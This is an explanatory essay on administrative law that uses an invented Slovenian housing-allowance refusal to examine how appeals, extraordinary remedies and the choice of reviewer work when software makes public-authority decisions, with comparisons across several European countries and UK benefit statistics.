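# Independent review of administrative decisions made by AI

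## Appeals, extraordinary remedies and the transfer of a case to another decision-maker

An administrative decision is a binding ruling by a public authority on one person's rights or duties, such as a tax assessment, a building permit or the refusal of a benefit. Authorities issue a great many of these decisions and get some of them wrong. Administrative law therefore gives the person concerned remedies, which are legal means of having a decision changed or set aside. The most important remedy is the appeal, which in much of Europe transfers the case from the authority that decided it to another, usually higher, authority.

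Many authorities now use software to prepare decisions, and in some fields the software produces the decision without an official judging the individual case. Most of the law on appeals is older than this practice. Poland's code of administrative procedure, for example, dates from 1960 and Slovenia's from 1999. Anyone organising an appeal against an AI system's decision has to work with these older rules and know when they require a different decision-maker.

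### One refusal, from decision to court

Ms Novak, an invented applicant in Slovenia, applies for a housing allowance of 300 euros a month. Shortly before, a former employer made her a one-off payment for unused leave. The AI system that processes applications counts this payment as regular monthly income, which puts her over the income limit, and it produces a refusal. The refusal is the first-instance decision, the original decision before any appeal. The example assumes that no special law on housing benefits displaces the general rules in the *General Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), available in an unofficial English translation from the Slovenian government.

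Under Article 9 of that Act, the authority must let a party comment on all the relevant facts before deciding. A short letter asking Ms Novak whether the payment would recur might have settled the matter at that stage. The authority must also give reasons. In *Challenges in Exercising the Right to Appeal*, Kovač (2024) examined about 120 questions about appeals put to a Slovenian advice service for officials and citizens. She classes a missing statement of reasons as an essential procedural error, and says the most common such error in Slovenia is failure to hear the party.

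Ms Novak can appeal because she has a decision. If a ministry's chatbot had only told her, wrongly, that she did not qualify, she would have nothing to appeal against. *The Challenges of AI in Administrative Law* (Jakubek-Lalik, 2024) distinguishes, for Poland, between tools that give information and tools that authorities use in issuing binding decisions. A less clear case is an algorithm that simply blocks an application for a bonus. *Case 1* (Zußner, 2026) discusses this hypothetical and concludes that in Austria the block would count as a formal rejection, which the applicant could challenge like any other.

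The time limit for an appeal starts when the authority serves (formally delivers) the decision. The law sometimes treats a letter as delivered without proof that it arrived, for example on the fifteenth day after dispatch. In one of Kovač's cases, the tax authority sent a notice to a child, and the parents learned of the debt only from the later enforcement order. The time limit had never started because the authority should have served the parents. An automated mailing to the wrong person would have the same result.

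Ms Novak has 15 days to appeal, so if the office serves the refusal on 5 March, she must appeal by 20 March. If the office had not answered at all, she could appeal against its silence after two months, and the 15-day limit would not apply. She files the appeal with the office that refused her. The appeal must identify the decision and explain what is wrong with it, but it doesn't need legal language. Grounds of appeal include misapplied law, essential procedural errors, and wrong or incomplete fact-finding. She can raise the last of these with one sentence stating that the payment was a one-off.

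The office first checks whether the appeal is admissible and on time and whether Ms Novak is entitled to bring it. If it agrees with her, it may issue a substitute decision granting the allowance. On Kovač's reading, it should do so only if the new decision gives her everything she asked for, and the officials who handled the case before may take part. Otherwise, the office sends the file to the higher authority. The competent ministry decides appeals against decisions of an administrative unit, which is a local office of the state administration.

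An appeal normally suspends the decision while it is pending. This protects someone ordered to pay money or demolish a shed. It does little for Ms Novak, because a refusal contains nothing to enforce, and she goes without 300 euros a month until the ministry decides.

The ministry can reject the appeal as inadmissible, dismiss it as unfounded or uphold it. In exceptional cases it can change the decision to the appellant's disadvantage. If it dismisses the appeal, or if Ms Novak does not appeal by 20 March, the refusal becomes "administratively final" under Slovenian law, which means that no further appeal is possible. After a dismissal she can still challenge the refusal in the Social Court. If she never appealed, the court will as a rule refuse to hear her case. Slovenian courts normally review whether the administration acted lawfully and do not decide the claim themselves. Once a court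 challenge is no longer possible either, the decision is fully final.

English translations use "final" in different senses. The Act distinguishes "administratively final" from "final". The translation of Slovenia's Administrative Dispute Act on Legislationline calls an administrative act "final" as soon as no ordinary remedy remains, and the English version of Poland's *Code of Administrative Procedures* uses "final" for decisions that nobody can appeal against within the administration. An official who has to establish whether a decision is final should therefore check whether the word refers to the end of administrative appeals or the end of court review.

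Few people appeal to the ministry. Kovač gives an appeal rate of about 3%, or roughly 300,000 appeals against up to ten million first-instance decisions a year. These figures don't show how often authorities err, because people also accept wrong decisions. But with so few appeals, a review system that relies on them alone leaves the great majority of decisions unexamined, including any in which the software made the same mistake as in Ms Novak's case with somebody else's leave payment.

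### Remedies against decisions that are already final

An ordinary remedy is one that a person uses before the decision becomes administratively final. Slovenian general law has only one, the appeal. Extraordinary remedies apply to decisions that are already final, and only on grounds listed in the statute. If Ms Novak misses the deadline in March and discovers the error in May, she needs one of these grounds, and it is not enough that the decision was wrong.

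Kovač counts five extraordinary remedies in Slovenia. The most frequent is the reopening of the procedure, in which the authority takes up a closed case again on one of ten grounds. The supervisory right (five grounds) lets a supervising authority act against an unlawful decision. A declaration of nullity (six grounds) treats a decision as void because of an especially grave defect. Extraordinary annulment (one ground) is meant for emergencies. The fifth remedy, under Article 273 of the Act, lets an authority change or annul its own decision while a court action against it is pending, if this satisfies the claimant.

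Poland has a similar division. Pszczyński, in *Administrative Decisions in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes general proceedings, which run through one or two instances, and extraordinary proceedings, in which an authority reviews a decision from either instance. Article 16 of the Polish code allows changes to final decisions only where statute provides for them. Both countries limit such changes for the sake of legal certainty, because people and authorities must at some point be able to rely on a decision, even an imperfect one.

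Remedies also differ in whether they apply retroactively. An annulment treats the decision as though it had never existed, while an abrogation removes it only for the future. If Ms Novak succeeds after six months, an annulment entitles her to the 1,800 euros of allowance she has already lost as well as to future payments, whereas an abrogation entitles her only to future payments. Anyone who corrects a faulty automated decision should check whether the chosen remedy allows retroactive effect or only future effect.

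More remedies do not necessarily mean more protection. Kovač considers Slovenia's six remedies too many because several cover the same errors, which leaves parties and officials unsure which one to use. She would reduce the number, and points to proposals for a European procedure act with only two.

### Replacing a decision or sending it back

If the ministry finds that Ms Novak is right, it can either replace the refusal with its own decision and grant the allowance, or set the refusal aside and send the case back to the office for a new decision.

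Slovenian law largely lets the ministry choose whether to decide an appealed case itself or send it back. The Ombudsman in 2017 and the National Council in 2018 called for the appeal body to be required to decide the case itself, so that people would get a usable decision sooner. Kovač disagrees because she thinks the purpose of an appeal is to review the lower authority's work, not redo it, and that the authority learns from a case returned with instructions. She accepts that the appeal body should generally correct defects itself, but would send a case back if correcting them meant repeating all or much of the first procedure.

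Poland has moved further towards having the appeal authority replace a decision instead of sending the case back. *Deregulation of Appeal Procedure in Administrative Proceedings* (Kędziora, 2025) traces the change to a 2017 reform, whose drafters thought that appeal authorities sent back far too many cases. An appeal authority may now send a case back only if the first authority broke procedural rules and the part of the case that still needs clarifying significantly affects the outcome. The appellant can also ask the appeal authority to gather the missing evidence itself. Under the consolidated court procedure statute (Kancelaria Sejmu), administrative courts hear a special objection against decisions that send a case back.

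A Polish appeal authority that sends a case back must name the circumstances the first authority has to examine and explain any provisions that authority misread. Since 2025 these instructions expressly bind the first authority unless the law changes in the meantime. The appeal authority cannot dictate the result, and the first authority must still weigh the completed evidence itself. If the first authority ignores the instructions, the appeal authority can demand an explanation in an internal inquiry that excludes the citizen. Kędziora doubts that this extra procedure counts as deregulation.

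The choice matters more when software made the first decision. If the ministry sends Ms Novak's file back and the office runs the same data through the same system, it will probably refuse her again. Instructions bind officials but have no effect on a program until someone alters it, corrects the entry for the payment or takes the case out of the automatic process. Since one payslip settles the disputed fact, the ministry has good reason to decide this case itself. If the office had never collected her income records, the ministry would have a stronger reason to send the case back, with an instruction that an official handle it.

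A new decision may also come years after the first, and by then Ms Novak may have a better-paid job. Kovač finds Slovenian case law inconsistent on whether the authority should use the facts at the time of the old decision or the new one, and wants the legislature to settle the point.

Courts face the same choice between returning a case to the authority and deciding it themselves. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a companion study to Zußner's, describes how Austrian law handles this for a decision made with an irrational recruitment algorithm. If the Constitutional Court strikes down the legal basis for using the algorithm, the administrative court annuls the decision and the authority has to decide again. If the legal basis is sound, the administrative court decides the matter itself.

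### The transfer of competence and its names

In administrative law, competence is the legal power to decide a case. When Ms Novak appeals, competence over her case passes from the office to the ministry. The statute makes this transfer of competence a consequence of the appeal, and the office has no say in it.

Lawyers also speak of devolution, or the devolutive effect of an appeal. Kovač calls the Slovenian appeal "always devolutive", meaning that a different and higher authority decides it. Kędziora writes of a "transfer of powers" to the authority of second instance. The European Patent Office limits the effect to the subject-matter of the appeal. Under the case law collected in its *Appeal procedure*, for example, the first-instance department can still decide a request about the minutes of its own hearing.

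Most Slovenian lawyers think that an office that has failed to answer an application may not issue its late decision once the applicant has appealed against the silence, because the appeal has already transferred the case to another decision-maker. Kovač records a minority who think it may.

Not every remedy transfers the case to another decision-maker. In Slovenia, neither the reopening of a procedure nor the substitute decision does. In Poland, where a minister or a local government appeals board has decided at first instance, the party can ask the same authority to reconsider the case. Kędziora considers it secondary whether a higher authority or the same one conducts the second examination, as long as the party gets two examinations of the merits. That is a defensible reading of the two-instance principle for human officials, who can change their minds or pass the file to a colleague.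 It is much less convincing if the same program conducts both examinations. Requiring a truly different decision-maker needs a justification beyond the remedy being called an "appeal".

Translations sometimes call the upward transfer "delegation of competence". The term is a poor choice because in English legal writing delegation normally means that an authority gives its own power to somebody else, typically a subordinate or an agency. Hubkova's *EU administrative decision making delegated to machines* uses "delegation of competences" for giving powers to agencies and compares it with "cyber-delegation", Hofmann's term for giving administrative tasks to automated systems. The English version of the Slovenian Act uses "delegated state authority" for tasks that the state passes down to municipalities. The Slovene adjective there, *prenesena*, literally means "transferred", which may explain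 why the same English word is used for both ideas. Neither Kovač nor Kędziora calls the transfer of a case on appeal a delegation.

Confusing an appeal with a delegation could do damage when an AI makes the decision. An office that lets a program decide housing applications has, in substance, delegated its own task. Ms Novak's appeal is supposed to take the case away from that office. Calling the appeal a "delegation" can suggest that the office could satisfy it by passing the file to a second program under its own control.

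### Fully automated and AI-supported decisions

In a fully automated decision, software produces the outcome without a human judging the individual case. In an AI-supported decision, a human decides after an AI system has supplied a draft, a score or a recommendation. German federal law has had fully automated procedures since 2017, and *Germany* (2026), a chapter in a comparative study, distinguishes them from procedures in which software handles only some of the internal steps. According to Jancat's *Automation of processes*, Slovakia has no administrative procedure that runs fully automatically up to and including the decision. In Slovenia, a decision that a system generates automatically may carry a facsimile instead of a signature, but Kovač finds no rule that lets an information system replace the authorised official. Ms Novak could therefore challenge a fully automated refusal of her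 application on that ground alone.

A signature does not show which kind of decision a reviewer has in front of them. Every year between January and March, Polish municipalities issue property-tax decisions by the thousand. Software calculates them from the register and an official signs them. Pszczyński points out that nobody has the time to check each one, and calls the signature a legal fiction. Data-protection law looks at substance too. The EU guidelines of 2018, which the Spanish data protection authority quotes in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and the competence to change the decision, and considers all the relevant data. (The related right to human intervention, which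 lets somebody demand that a person look at a fully automated decision, does not by itself move the case to another authority.)

The reviewer's first task is therefore to find out whether any official opened Ms Novak's file, saw the payslip and had the power to depart from the proposed refusal.

It is just as important to know what kind of software was used. Rule-based software applies instructions that people wrote, while a system that learns from data follows patterns it derived from past examples, which nobody has written down as a rule. Ms Novak's refusal could have come from either. If a programmer wrote a rule that counts every payment from an employer as monthly income, the reviewer can ask for the rule, compare it with the statute and expect the same error in every similar case. But if a model trained on old files labelled her payment as a salary, there may be no rule to read, and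 the reviewer has to check the label against the documents.

Public debate often calls both rule-based and machine-learning systems AI. *The Role of Automated Decision-Making in Modern Administrative Law* (Rudolf and Kovač, 2024) discusses Slovenia's e-Welfare system, which automates the processing of benefit applications, alongside the tax administration's search for evasion, and mentions machine learning only for the tax system. The Polish property-tax decisions are rule-based. The Warsaw parking control that Pszczyński describes is also rule-based in its decisive step, where software compares photographed number plates with the list of paid fees. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the best-known failure in automated welfare, was rule-based too and involved no machine learning. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year and demanded money back on that basis, an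 error closely related to Ms Novak's.

*When is a decision automated?* cites the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021, as an example of harm from decisions that were not fully automated, although the tax authority used a risk model that learned from data. The same study mentions the British visa algorithm, which officials defended by saying that the tool did not make the final decision. Neither case shows how an appeal against a fully automated decision by a learning system works in practice. Slovenian experience adds little so far. Kovač studied an advice service with roughly 1,200 questions, and automated decision-making hardly appears in the section on appeals.

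## Choosing who hears the appeal

Ms Novak cannot choose who hears her appeal, because Slovenian law sends it to the ministry. Legislators and, within limits, the authorities that organise reviews make that choice. They can leave an appeal with the authority that made the decision, move it to a higher authority, or give it to an independent tribunal or a court. Most of the traditional reasons for preferring an outside reviewer assume that a person made the first decision, so they need rechecking when software made it.

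### The legal minimum

Kovač (2024), in *Administrative Appeal in Slovenian Practice*, names four provisions that protect people in administrative procedures, two of them from the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 entitles a person to a fair hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal, in disputes over civil rights and obligations and in criminal cases. It normally covers benefit disputes and can cover tax penalties, but it does not cover ordinary tax assessments. Article 13 applies when someone has an arguable complaint that the state has violated a Convention right. It entitles them to an effective remedy before a national authority, which need not be a court.

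Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy and an impartial hearing before an independent tribunal to people whose rights under EU law have been violated. Article 41 requires the EU's own institutions to handle each person's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time.

These provisions do not require an independent tribunal at every stage. The European Court of Human Rights accepts a first review inside the administration if a court with full power to examine the case can review it afterwards. A ministry may therefore hear Ms Novak's appeal even though it is part of the executive. Its impartiality matters more when the court is willing to examine less of the case.

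A remedy must also work in practice. Đanić Čeko and Kovač, in *Comparative Analysis of an Administrative Appeal in Croatian, Slovenian, and EU Law*, consider that an appeal often fails to protect people if it stays with the same authority, does not suspend the decision or takes unreasonably long. Independence can conflict with speed, since an outside body with a long queue may leave someone without money for most of a year.

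### Five reasons for a different decision-maker

The best-known reason for independent review is that nobody should judge their own case. This applies to the authority that bought the program, even though the program itself has nothing to gain from refusing Ms Novak. Suppose that the housing office handles 20,000 applications a year, and that its system wrongly refuses 2% of applicants because it misreads a one-off payment. That makes 400 wrong refusals a year, worth 3,600 euros each, or 1.44 million euros in all. When an official admits a single mistake, it costs the office one allowance. If the office admits this mistake, it may have to reopen 400 files, explain itself to the ministry and start a dispute with the supplier. Automation can therefore give the authority a much larger stake in a single appeal.

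People also tend to defend what they have already decided. An official who refused Ms Novak in March may read her appeal in April looking for reasons why the refusal was right. This concern does not apply to a program, which has no pride or career to protect. But it does apply to the managers who selected the system and the officials who assured the ministry that it worked, so they are poor candidates for hearing the appeal, even if none of them ever saw the file.

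Another reason is that a second look finds errors. Even the same official may catch a mistake the second time, for example by reading a page they skipped before. A rule-based program given the same data repeats its refusal. Some learning systems vary from one run to the next, but a different answer shows only that the system is unstable on that case. A second look at an automated decision needs something the first lacked, such as a missing payslip, a different method or a person who asks what a payment was for. Testing is needed to find out whether a different program would make different mistakes.

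Higher authorities hear appeals partly to keep practice uniform. Kovač lists consistency across a field of administration as one function of the appeal, alongside protecting the party. Where fifty officials apply the same housing law, a ministry will find differences to correct. If every office uses one program, practice is largely uniform from the start, but an error in how the program treats leave payments will affect every office. The ministry's main task is then to check the shared practice against the statute. It still has to correct differences where municipalities buy different products, or where an update in June makes the system refuse cases it would have granted in May.

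Finally, the public is supposed to trust an outsider more. This reason clearly still applies when software makes the decision, since Ms Novak has little cause to accept an assurance that the system has checked itself. But it is a weak guide on its own. People may wrongly trust an outsider who merely repeats the program's result, and an appellant who receives similar letters from two authorities cannot tell whether this has happened.

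The case for a different decision-maker on appeal is at least as strong for AI decisions as for human ones, though it depends less on the psychology of the person who decided. The authority behind the system has an interest in the matter, and a fault in the system repeats in every case of the same kind. When authorities organise reviews, they should look for a reviewer who has no such interest and does not share the system's faults.

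### Excluding an official and excluding a system

Many procedural codes protect impartiality by removing individuals from a case. Article 24 of the Polish code of administrative procedure excludes an official who took part in issuing the contested decision, and the official's superior then assigns somebody else. If the excluded official takes part anyway, the case can be reopened even after the decision has become final. Kovač explains that Slovenian law similarly treats the participation of a person who should have stood aside as one of seven essential procedural errors.

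Suppose Ms Novak had applied in Poland and a Mr Zieliński signed the refusal that the software proposed. If he later joins the body that hears appeals, he may not hear hers. A colleague who drafted the reasons for him would probably have to stand aside as well. It is less clear whether the technician who set the program's income rule two years earlier would have to do so. He took no part in issuing this decision, so the wording of the exclusion rule hardly covers him, but Polish law also allows an official to be excluded if there are other reasons to doubt his impartiality. The exclusion rule does not mention the program, which is not an official.

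The rule has an odd result in mass procedures such as the Polish property tax. It bars the person who signed the decision from taking part in the appeal, even though he may have done nothing but sign it. His replacement can still use the software that determined the amount.

A legislator who also wanted to exclude the system from hearing the appeal would have to define what counts as the same system. Excluding one installation would achieve nothing, because a copy on the ministry's server contains the same rules. Excluding the version would be better if the new version corrected the fault, but somebody would first have to check that it did. A wider rule could exclude every product that shares a supplier, an underlying model or training data with the first one. Even this might not help Ms Novak, because if the error lies in an income register that lists her leave payment as salary, any program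 that reads the register will start from the same false entry.

It makes more sense to exclude the system from particular tasks. The reviewer needs to see the original output to find out what went wrong, but the system should not summarize the facts for the reviewer, select the documents or draft the new decision. If it does any of these, it has taken part in the appeal, even if a person signs the new decision. An authority can put these limits in its working instructions without waiting for legislation, and record in each file which software the reviewer used and for what.

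### A transfer in form only

Suppose the ministry receives Ms Novak's file, runs the data through the program the office used and gets the same refusal. An official puts the result on the ministry's letterhead and dismisses the appeal. The right authority has issued the decision, but the transfer of competence to a higher authority is only formal, because the ministry has applied the same rule to the same question and nobody has looked at the payslip.

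A higher authority may even be less impartial than the office below it. Ministries often buy or commission software centrally and then require local offices to use it. The local official may know from experience that the system misreads leave payments, while the ministry has to defend its spending and a public promise. The ministry should therefore count as the owner of the contested system when deciding who hears the appeal, even though it ranks above the local office.

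Anyone judging whether a transfer was real should therefore ask who commissioned the software, who can order changes to it, and whether the higher body took the disputed facts from the original documents or from fields the software had filled in. If the ministry owns the system and has only the software's data, the case needs an outside reviewer, or at least an official who works from the documents and has no responsibility for the system.

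### Four reviewers compared

*Case 5* (Zußner, Wang and co-contributors, 2026) discusses an invented taxpayer, Mrs Lupin, under several legal systems. An AI-driven program has led to a demand for more tax, and the tax authority cannot explain it. The contributors' answers show how differently countries assign the task of review. Figures from British social security are more useful on the speed of review. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, covers internal reviews of a disability benefit, and *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) covers the appeals that follow.

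| Reviewer | Speed | Cost | Independence | Power to replace the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same authority | UK disability benefit: median of 43 days for new claims; French tax claims: six months allowed | Lowest, since staff and file are already there | Lowest | Usually full |
| Higher authority | Slovenia: two months allowed by statute | Moderate; a second set of officials reads the file | Separate from the office, often part of the same hierarchy | Full in many systems, sometimes with the option of sending the case back |
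| Independent tribunal | UK social security: mean of 37 weeks | High; judges, often expert members, and hearings | High | Full in UK benefit cases |
| Court | Usually slow, and often the last stage | Highest, particularly if the person needs a lawyer | Highest | Ranges from annulment only to a complete new decision |

The cost entries are a ranking based on who has to take part. Delay also costs the appellant money. At 300 euros a month, Ms Novak would lose about 420 euros over 43 days without the allowance and about 2,550 euros over 37 weeks. A British claimant has to complete the internal review before going to the tribunal, so the two periods add up.

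**The same authority.** In Germany, Mrs Lupin would first have to challenge the tax notice before the tax agency that issued it, which would have to review the decision in full. In France she would also start with the tax authority, which must give reasons if it rejects her claim. In both countries she could go to court afterwards. An authority reviewing its own automated decision has a practical advantage over every other reviewer, because it can usually have the software corrected as well as the decision. But it also has the strongest motive to conclude that the software needs no correction.

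**A higher authority.** Under Chinese law, as Zußner and Wang describe it, the tax authority one level up can examine whether the demand was reasonable as well as lawful. A court with narrower powers may be unable to review reasonableness. The higher authority can also ask the lower one for explanations and evidence. English translations call this procedure "administrative reconsideration", although a different authority conducts it, so the term is not a reliable guide to who the reviewer is in comparative material. The weakness of this option is that the higher authority belongs to the same hierarchy as the lower one and may use the same software.

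An **independent tribunal** is a specialised judicial body that hears appeals against public authorities. It has no stake in the software and, in benefit cases, it can hear the claimant and make the award itself. However, its capacity is limited. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, the British social security tribunal received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026 and completed 31,000. At the end of June it had 129,000 open cases, 63% more than a year earlier, although a data problem may have inflated the total by about 5,000. A faulty system that produces thousands of refusals could overwhelm a tribunal long before it had decided enough cases to reveal the pattern.

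The Austrian answer to Mrs Lupin's case is the clearest example of a court that takes over the whole decision. She appeals to the Federal Finance Court, a special administrative court for tax matters, which must establish all the relevant facts, assess them, decide what she owes and give its own reasons. It may not accept the algorithm's result without examining it. If the result is not transparent or rational enough, the court may not base its decision on it.

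This is fresh review, which is valuable when nobody can explain the software. The court can set Mrs Lupin's tax using her income and the tax statute, without knowing why the program arrived at another figure. The rule also achieves most of what excluding the system would, because the output loses its authority as soon as the case reaches the court.

Under the Austrian solution, the tax authority does not have to issue a new decision, and Mrs Lupin cannot force it to explain the algorithm. She gets the right tax bill, but the program may go on producing wrong ones for other people. A court that decides the merits should therefore at least send its reasons to whoever maintains the software, and the authority should name an official to act on them.

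German tax courts also investigate the facts themselves, and would order the agency to supply a breakdown of its calculation. They can then determine the tax because the agency has no discretion over the amount. The EU's courts, at the other end of the range, would annul the decision in a comparable case. The administration would then have to decide again, this time assessing the system's output and explaining how the system works. That may do more to expose a faulty system than the Austrian approach, but the person has to wait for another decision from the authority that got the first one wrong.

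In a simple dispute like Ms Novak's, the reviewer's power to replace the decision matters more than the reviewer's rank. A tribunal or court on the Austrian model would suit her well if it could decide quickly.

### Disability benefit appeals in the United Kingdom

The British figures allow a closer look at two of these reviewers. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. Officials decide claims, usually after an assessment by a health professional. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the department for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, and can then appeal to the tribunal. The decisions under review were made by officials rather than AI, but the figures are still useful for studying the reviewers.

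DWP reports that 26% of the reconsiderations completed in the quarter to April 2026 changed the award. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that the tribunal overturned 67% of the PIP decisions it cleared at a hearing between April and June 2026. The two percentages refer to very different groups of cases, so they do not show that the tribunal, as an outside reviewer, is more than twice as good at finding errors.

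DWP also follows a single group through every stage, the 3.6 million initial decisions it made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Out of every 1,000, about 200 led to a request for reconsideration, and DWP changed roughly 30, or 16% of those it completed. About 70 went to appeal. DWP conceded about 13 of these appeals (19%) before the hearing, and the tribunal overturned about 30 decisions, or 65% of those it cleared at a hearing. UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a government answer of 20 November 2026, gives the same share, 3% of initial decisions, for those made between April 2021 and March 2026.

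Reconsideration and tribunal hearings each changed about 110,000 decisions, but the tribunal's rate is much higher because far fewer cases reached it. Most claimants never challenged the decision, and only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. Claimants who appeal probably have stronger cases on average, or better advice, which raises the tribunal's rate. The department's concessions before the hearing lower it by removing cases that the claimant would have won. The net effect is unknown. A different result at the tribunal also doesn't necessarily mean that the first official misread the file, because the tribunal may have heard new evidence, such as the claimant's description of an ordinary day.

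The 3% figure also doesn't mean that the other 97% of decisions were right, because about 800 of every 1,000 never went to review. Some of the claimants in those cases had received what they wanted (54% of initial decisions granted an award), and others may have given up. Some appeals against recent decisions were still under way when the department compiled the figures.

Even the reconsideration rates of 26% and 16% measure different things. The 26% includes decisions from reviews of existing awards. It also includes refusals made without an assessment, for example because a form did not arrive in time, which can be simple to correct. The tribunal also overturns decisions from award reviews more often. It overturned 80% of those it decided at a hearing.

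To find out how well two reviewers perform, an authority would have to give both the same random sample of decisions, including some that nobody challenged. For automated decisions, the authority can use the system's records to draw the sample by type of case.

### The case for internal reconsideration

Lawyers tend to rank internal review last, and the authority's interest in its own software gives them another reason to do so. But Kovač warns against assuming that a remedy is less effective merely because it stays with the same authority. She gives the example of reopening a procedure and cites comparative studies and empirical research from Slovenia. This is compatible with the more sceptical view she took with Đanić Čeko, that such remedies often fall short, because how well they work depends on what the authority does when it reconsiders a decision.

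The British experience supports her. In 2019 the department began to contact claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to collect further oral or written evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December, according to DWP. The comparison has no control group, and the rate has since fallen back. Still, the large increase coincided with a change in how the department worked, while the reviewing authority stayed the same.

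Reconsideration also suits errors that repeat, because the authority holds the data on every case, while a tribunal deals only with the appellant in front of it. Once the authority accepts that the system misreads leave payments, it can search for every refusal with the same feature within days, at a fraction of the cost of 400 hearings.

The same figures also show the limits of internal review. Most completed reconsiderations left the award unchanged, yet the department then conceded 19% of the appeals before a hearing, and 45% of the appeals that concerned reviews of existing awards. New evidence may explain part of this, but the prospect of a hearing may also have led officials to read the file more carefully than they had at reconsideration. If so, internal review works better when an outside appeal is available, and an authority that abolished the outside appeal because its own reviews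 were going well might make those reviews worse.

An internal review of an automated decision is worth having as long as the reviewing official had no part in the decision or in choosing the system, the official works from the documents, and the person does not have to apply again if the review fails. The British procedure does not meet the last condition, because a claimant whose reconsideration fails has to lodge a separate appeal. Slovenia's substitute decision comes closer, since any appeal that the office does not grant goes on to the ministry. If the office reviewed the decision first, Ms Novak would wait a little longer, but she would not need to write a second letter to keep her appeal.

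## Checking whether the law lets software decide an appeal

Suppose the ministry wants to use its own program to decide Ms Novak's appeal. Even if this program is better than the one that refused her, the ministry first has to find out whether the law lets any program decide an appeal. It should look for the provision that allows software to make the first decision and check whether it also covers remedies. If it does not, the ministry has to find out who must decide the appeal instead.

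This order is useful because if the law doesn't allow an automated first decision, an automated decision on appeal is very unlikely to be lawful either, and the appellant already has a ground for challenging the refusal. Ms Novak has this ground if no official decided her case.

A reviewer should also use the text that was in force on the date of the contested decision. The Czech ban on automated decisions on remedies never got beyond a draft. Australia's bill on automated decisions in disability insurance became law in August 2026, and the best-known criticism of it concerns an earlier version. The UK's new rules apply only from 5 February 2026.

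### A legal basis for the first decision

In the EU, both data-protection law and administrative law require a legal basis for letting software decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. A housing office has no contract with Ms Novak, and her consent would hardly be free, so it needs a law that authorises the decision. *Automation of Administrative Proceedings in the Czech Republic* (Sharp, Nešpor and Klimentová, 2025) stresses that such a law must also contain suitable safeguards. These typically include a way to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

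Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A reviewer therefore has to find that other provision. An authority has discretion when the law leaves it a choice of outcome, such as whether to waive a repayment. It has a margin of assessment when the courts largely accept its evaluation, for example of a candidate's suitability for a post.

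Social benefits have their own rule in section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It allows automation as long as nothing in the individual case calls for an official. The authority must also consider relevant facts the applicant has stated that the automatic procedure would not pick up. If Ms Novak had applied in Germany and written on the form that her leave payment was a one-off, the office would have broken this rule by letting a program decide without taking the remark into account.

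Finland's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 May 2023 as part of the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may automate a case if it has judged beforehand that such cases need no individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the points that need it. The program must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes a system that derives its own rules from old case files.

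Hungary's general procedure code, as parliament passed it in 2016, set four conditions for automatic decision-making. A statute or government decree had to allow it, the authority had to hold all the data when the application arrived, the decision could not require weighing circumstances, and there could be no opposing party. Hungary has since reorganised its law on digital administration, so anyone reviewing a current decision should work from the consolidated code rather than a commentary on the 2016 text.

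In France, Article 47 of the Data Protection Act of 1978 allows fully automated administrative decisions, with no general exception for decisions that involve discretion, but it sets other conditions. The authority may not use sensitive data, such as data about health. It must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, or the decision is void. It must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in plain terms, how the algorithm applied to them. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council concluded from this condition that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

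**Czech Republic.** The Administrative Procedure Code neither prohibits nor authorises automated systems in general, and Sharp and colleagues find nothing in it that would let an authority issue a decision without an official. Section 59a of the Tax Code lets the tax administration use solely automated processing for work such as selecting returns for inspection, but not for issuing decisions. The administration must keep a description of the algorithm and the selection criteria for at least a year after last using them.

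Czech municipalities nevertheless automate a good deal of work that does not amount to a decision. When a camera records a speeding offence, the municipality sends the car's registered owner a letter inviting them to pay a fixed sum. If the owner pays, the municipality closes the matter, and if not, it investigates the offence in the ordinary way. Sharp and colleagues report that these letters often name a "Robot" with an identification number where the official's name would normally appear. Because the letter is not an administrative decision, the owner cannot appeal against it and can get ordinary proceedings only by not paying.

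A 2022 Council of Europe study, summarised in Handrlica (2026), *Stane se umělá inteligence nástrojem harmonizace správního práva procesního v Evropě?*, counted eight European states that had reported rules on automated administrative procedures, among them France and Germany. All eight made automation optional, required a statutory basis for it and left the person free to go to court. The study found much less agreement on everything else.

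### Whether the permission covers remedies

France has the clearest rule. Under the last paragraph of Article 47, an authority may not decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing of personal data. The Constitutional Council counted this ban among the safeguards when it upheld automated first decisions in 2018, so the legislature probably could not repeal the ban and still allow those decisions.

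The French rule requires human review, but not by a different authority. A person can appeal to the authority that made the decision or to its superior, and the ban covers both kinds of appeal. An official would have to look at Ms Novak's file, but that could be the official who chose the software.

In November 2024 five Czech members of parliament proposed a new section 15a of the Administrative Procedure Code, based largely on the German model. It would have let authorities carry out procedural acts without an official unless the nature of the case, the rights of the people concerned or the public interest required one. Only officials could have made decisions on remedies or carried out acts that involve discretion.

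The English translation by Sharp and colleagues refers to a decision on "an appeal". The Czech wording that Handrlica reprints uses *opravný prostředek*, the general term for a remedy. The difference would matter if somebody in Ms Novak's position missed the deadline and asked the authority to reopen the case. A ban limited to appeals would have let software decide that request, whereas the Czech wording, in its ordinary sense, would have required an official to decide it. A reviewer should look up the original term where a translation seems to settle who may decide.

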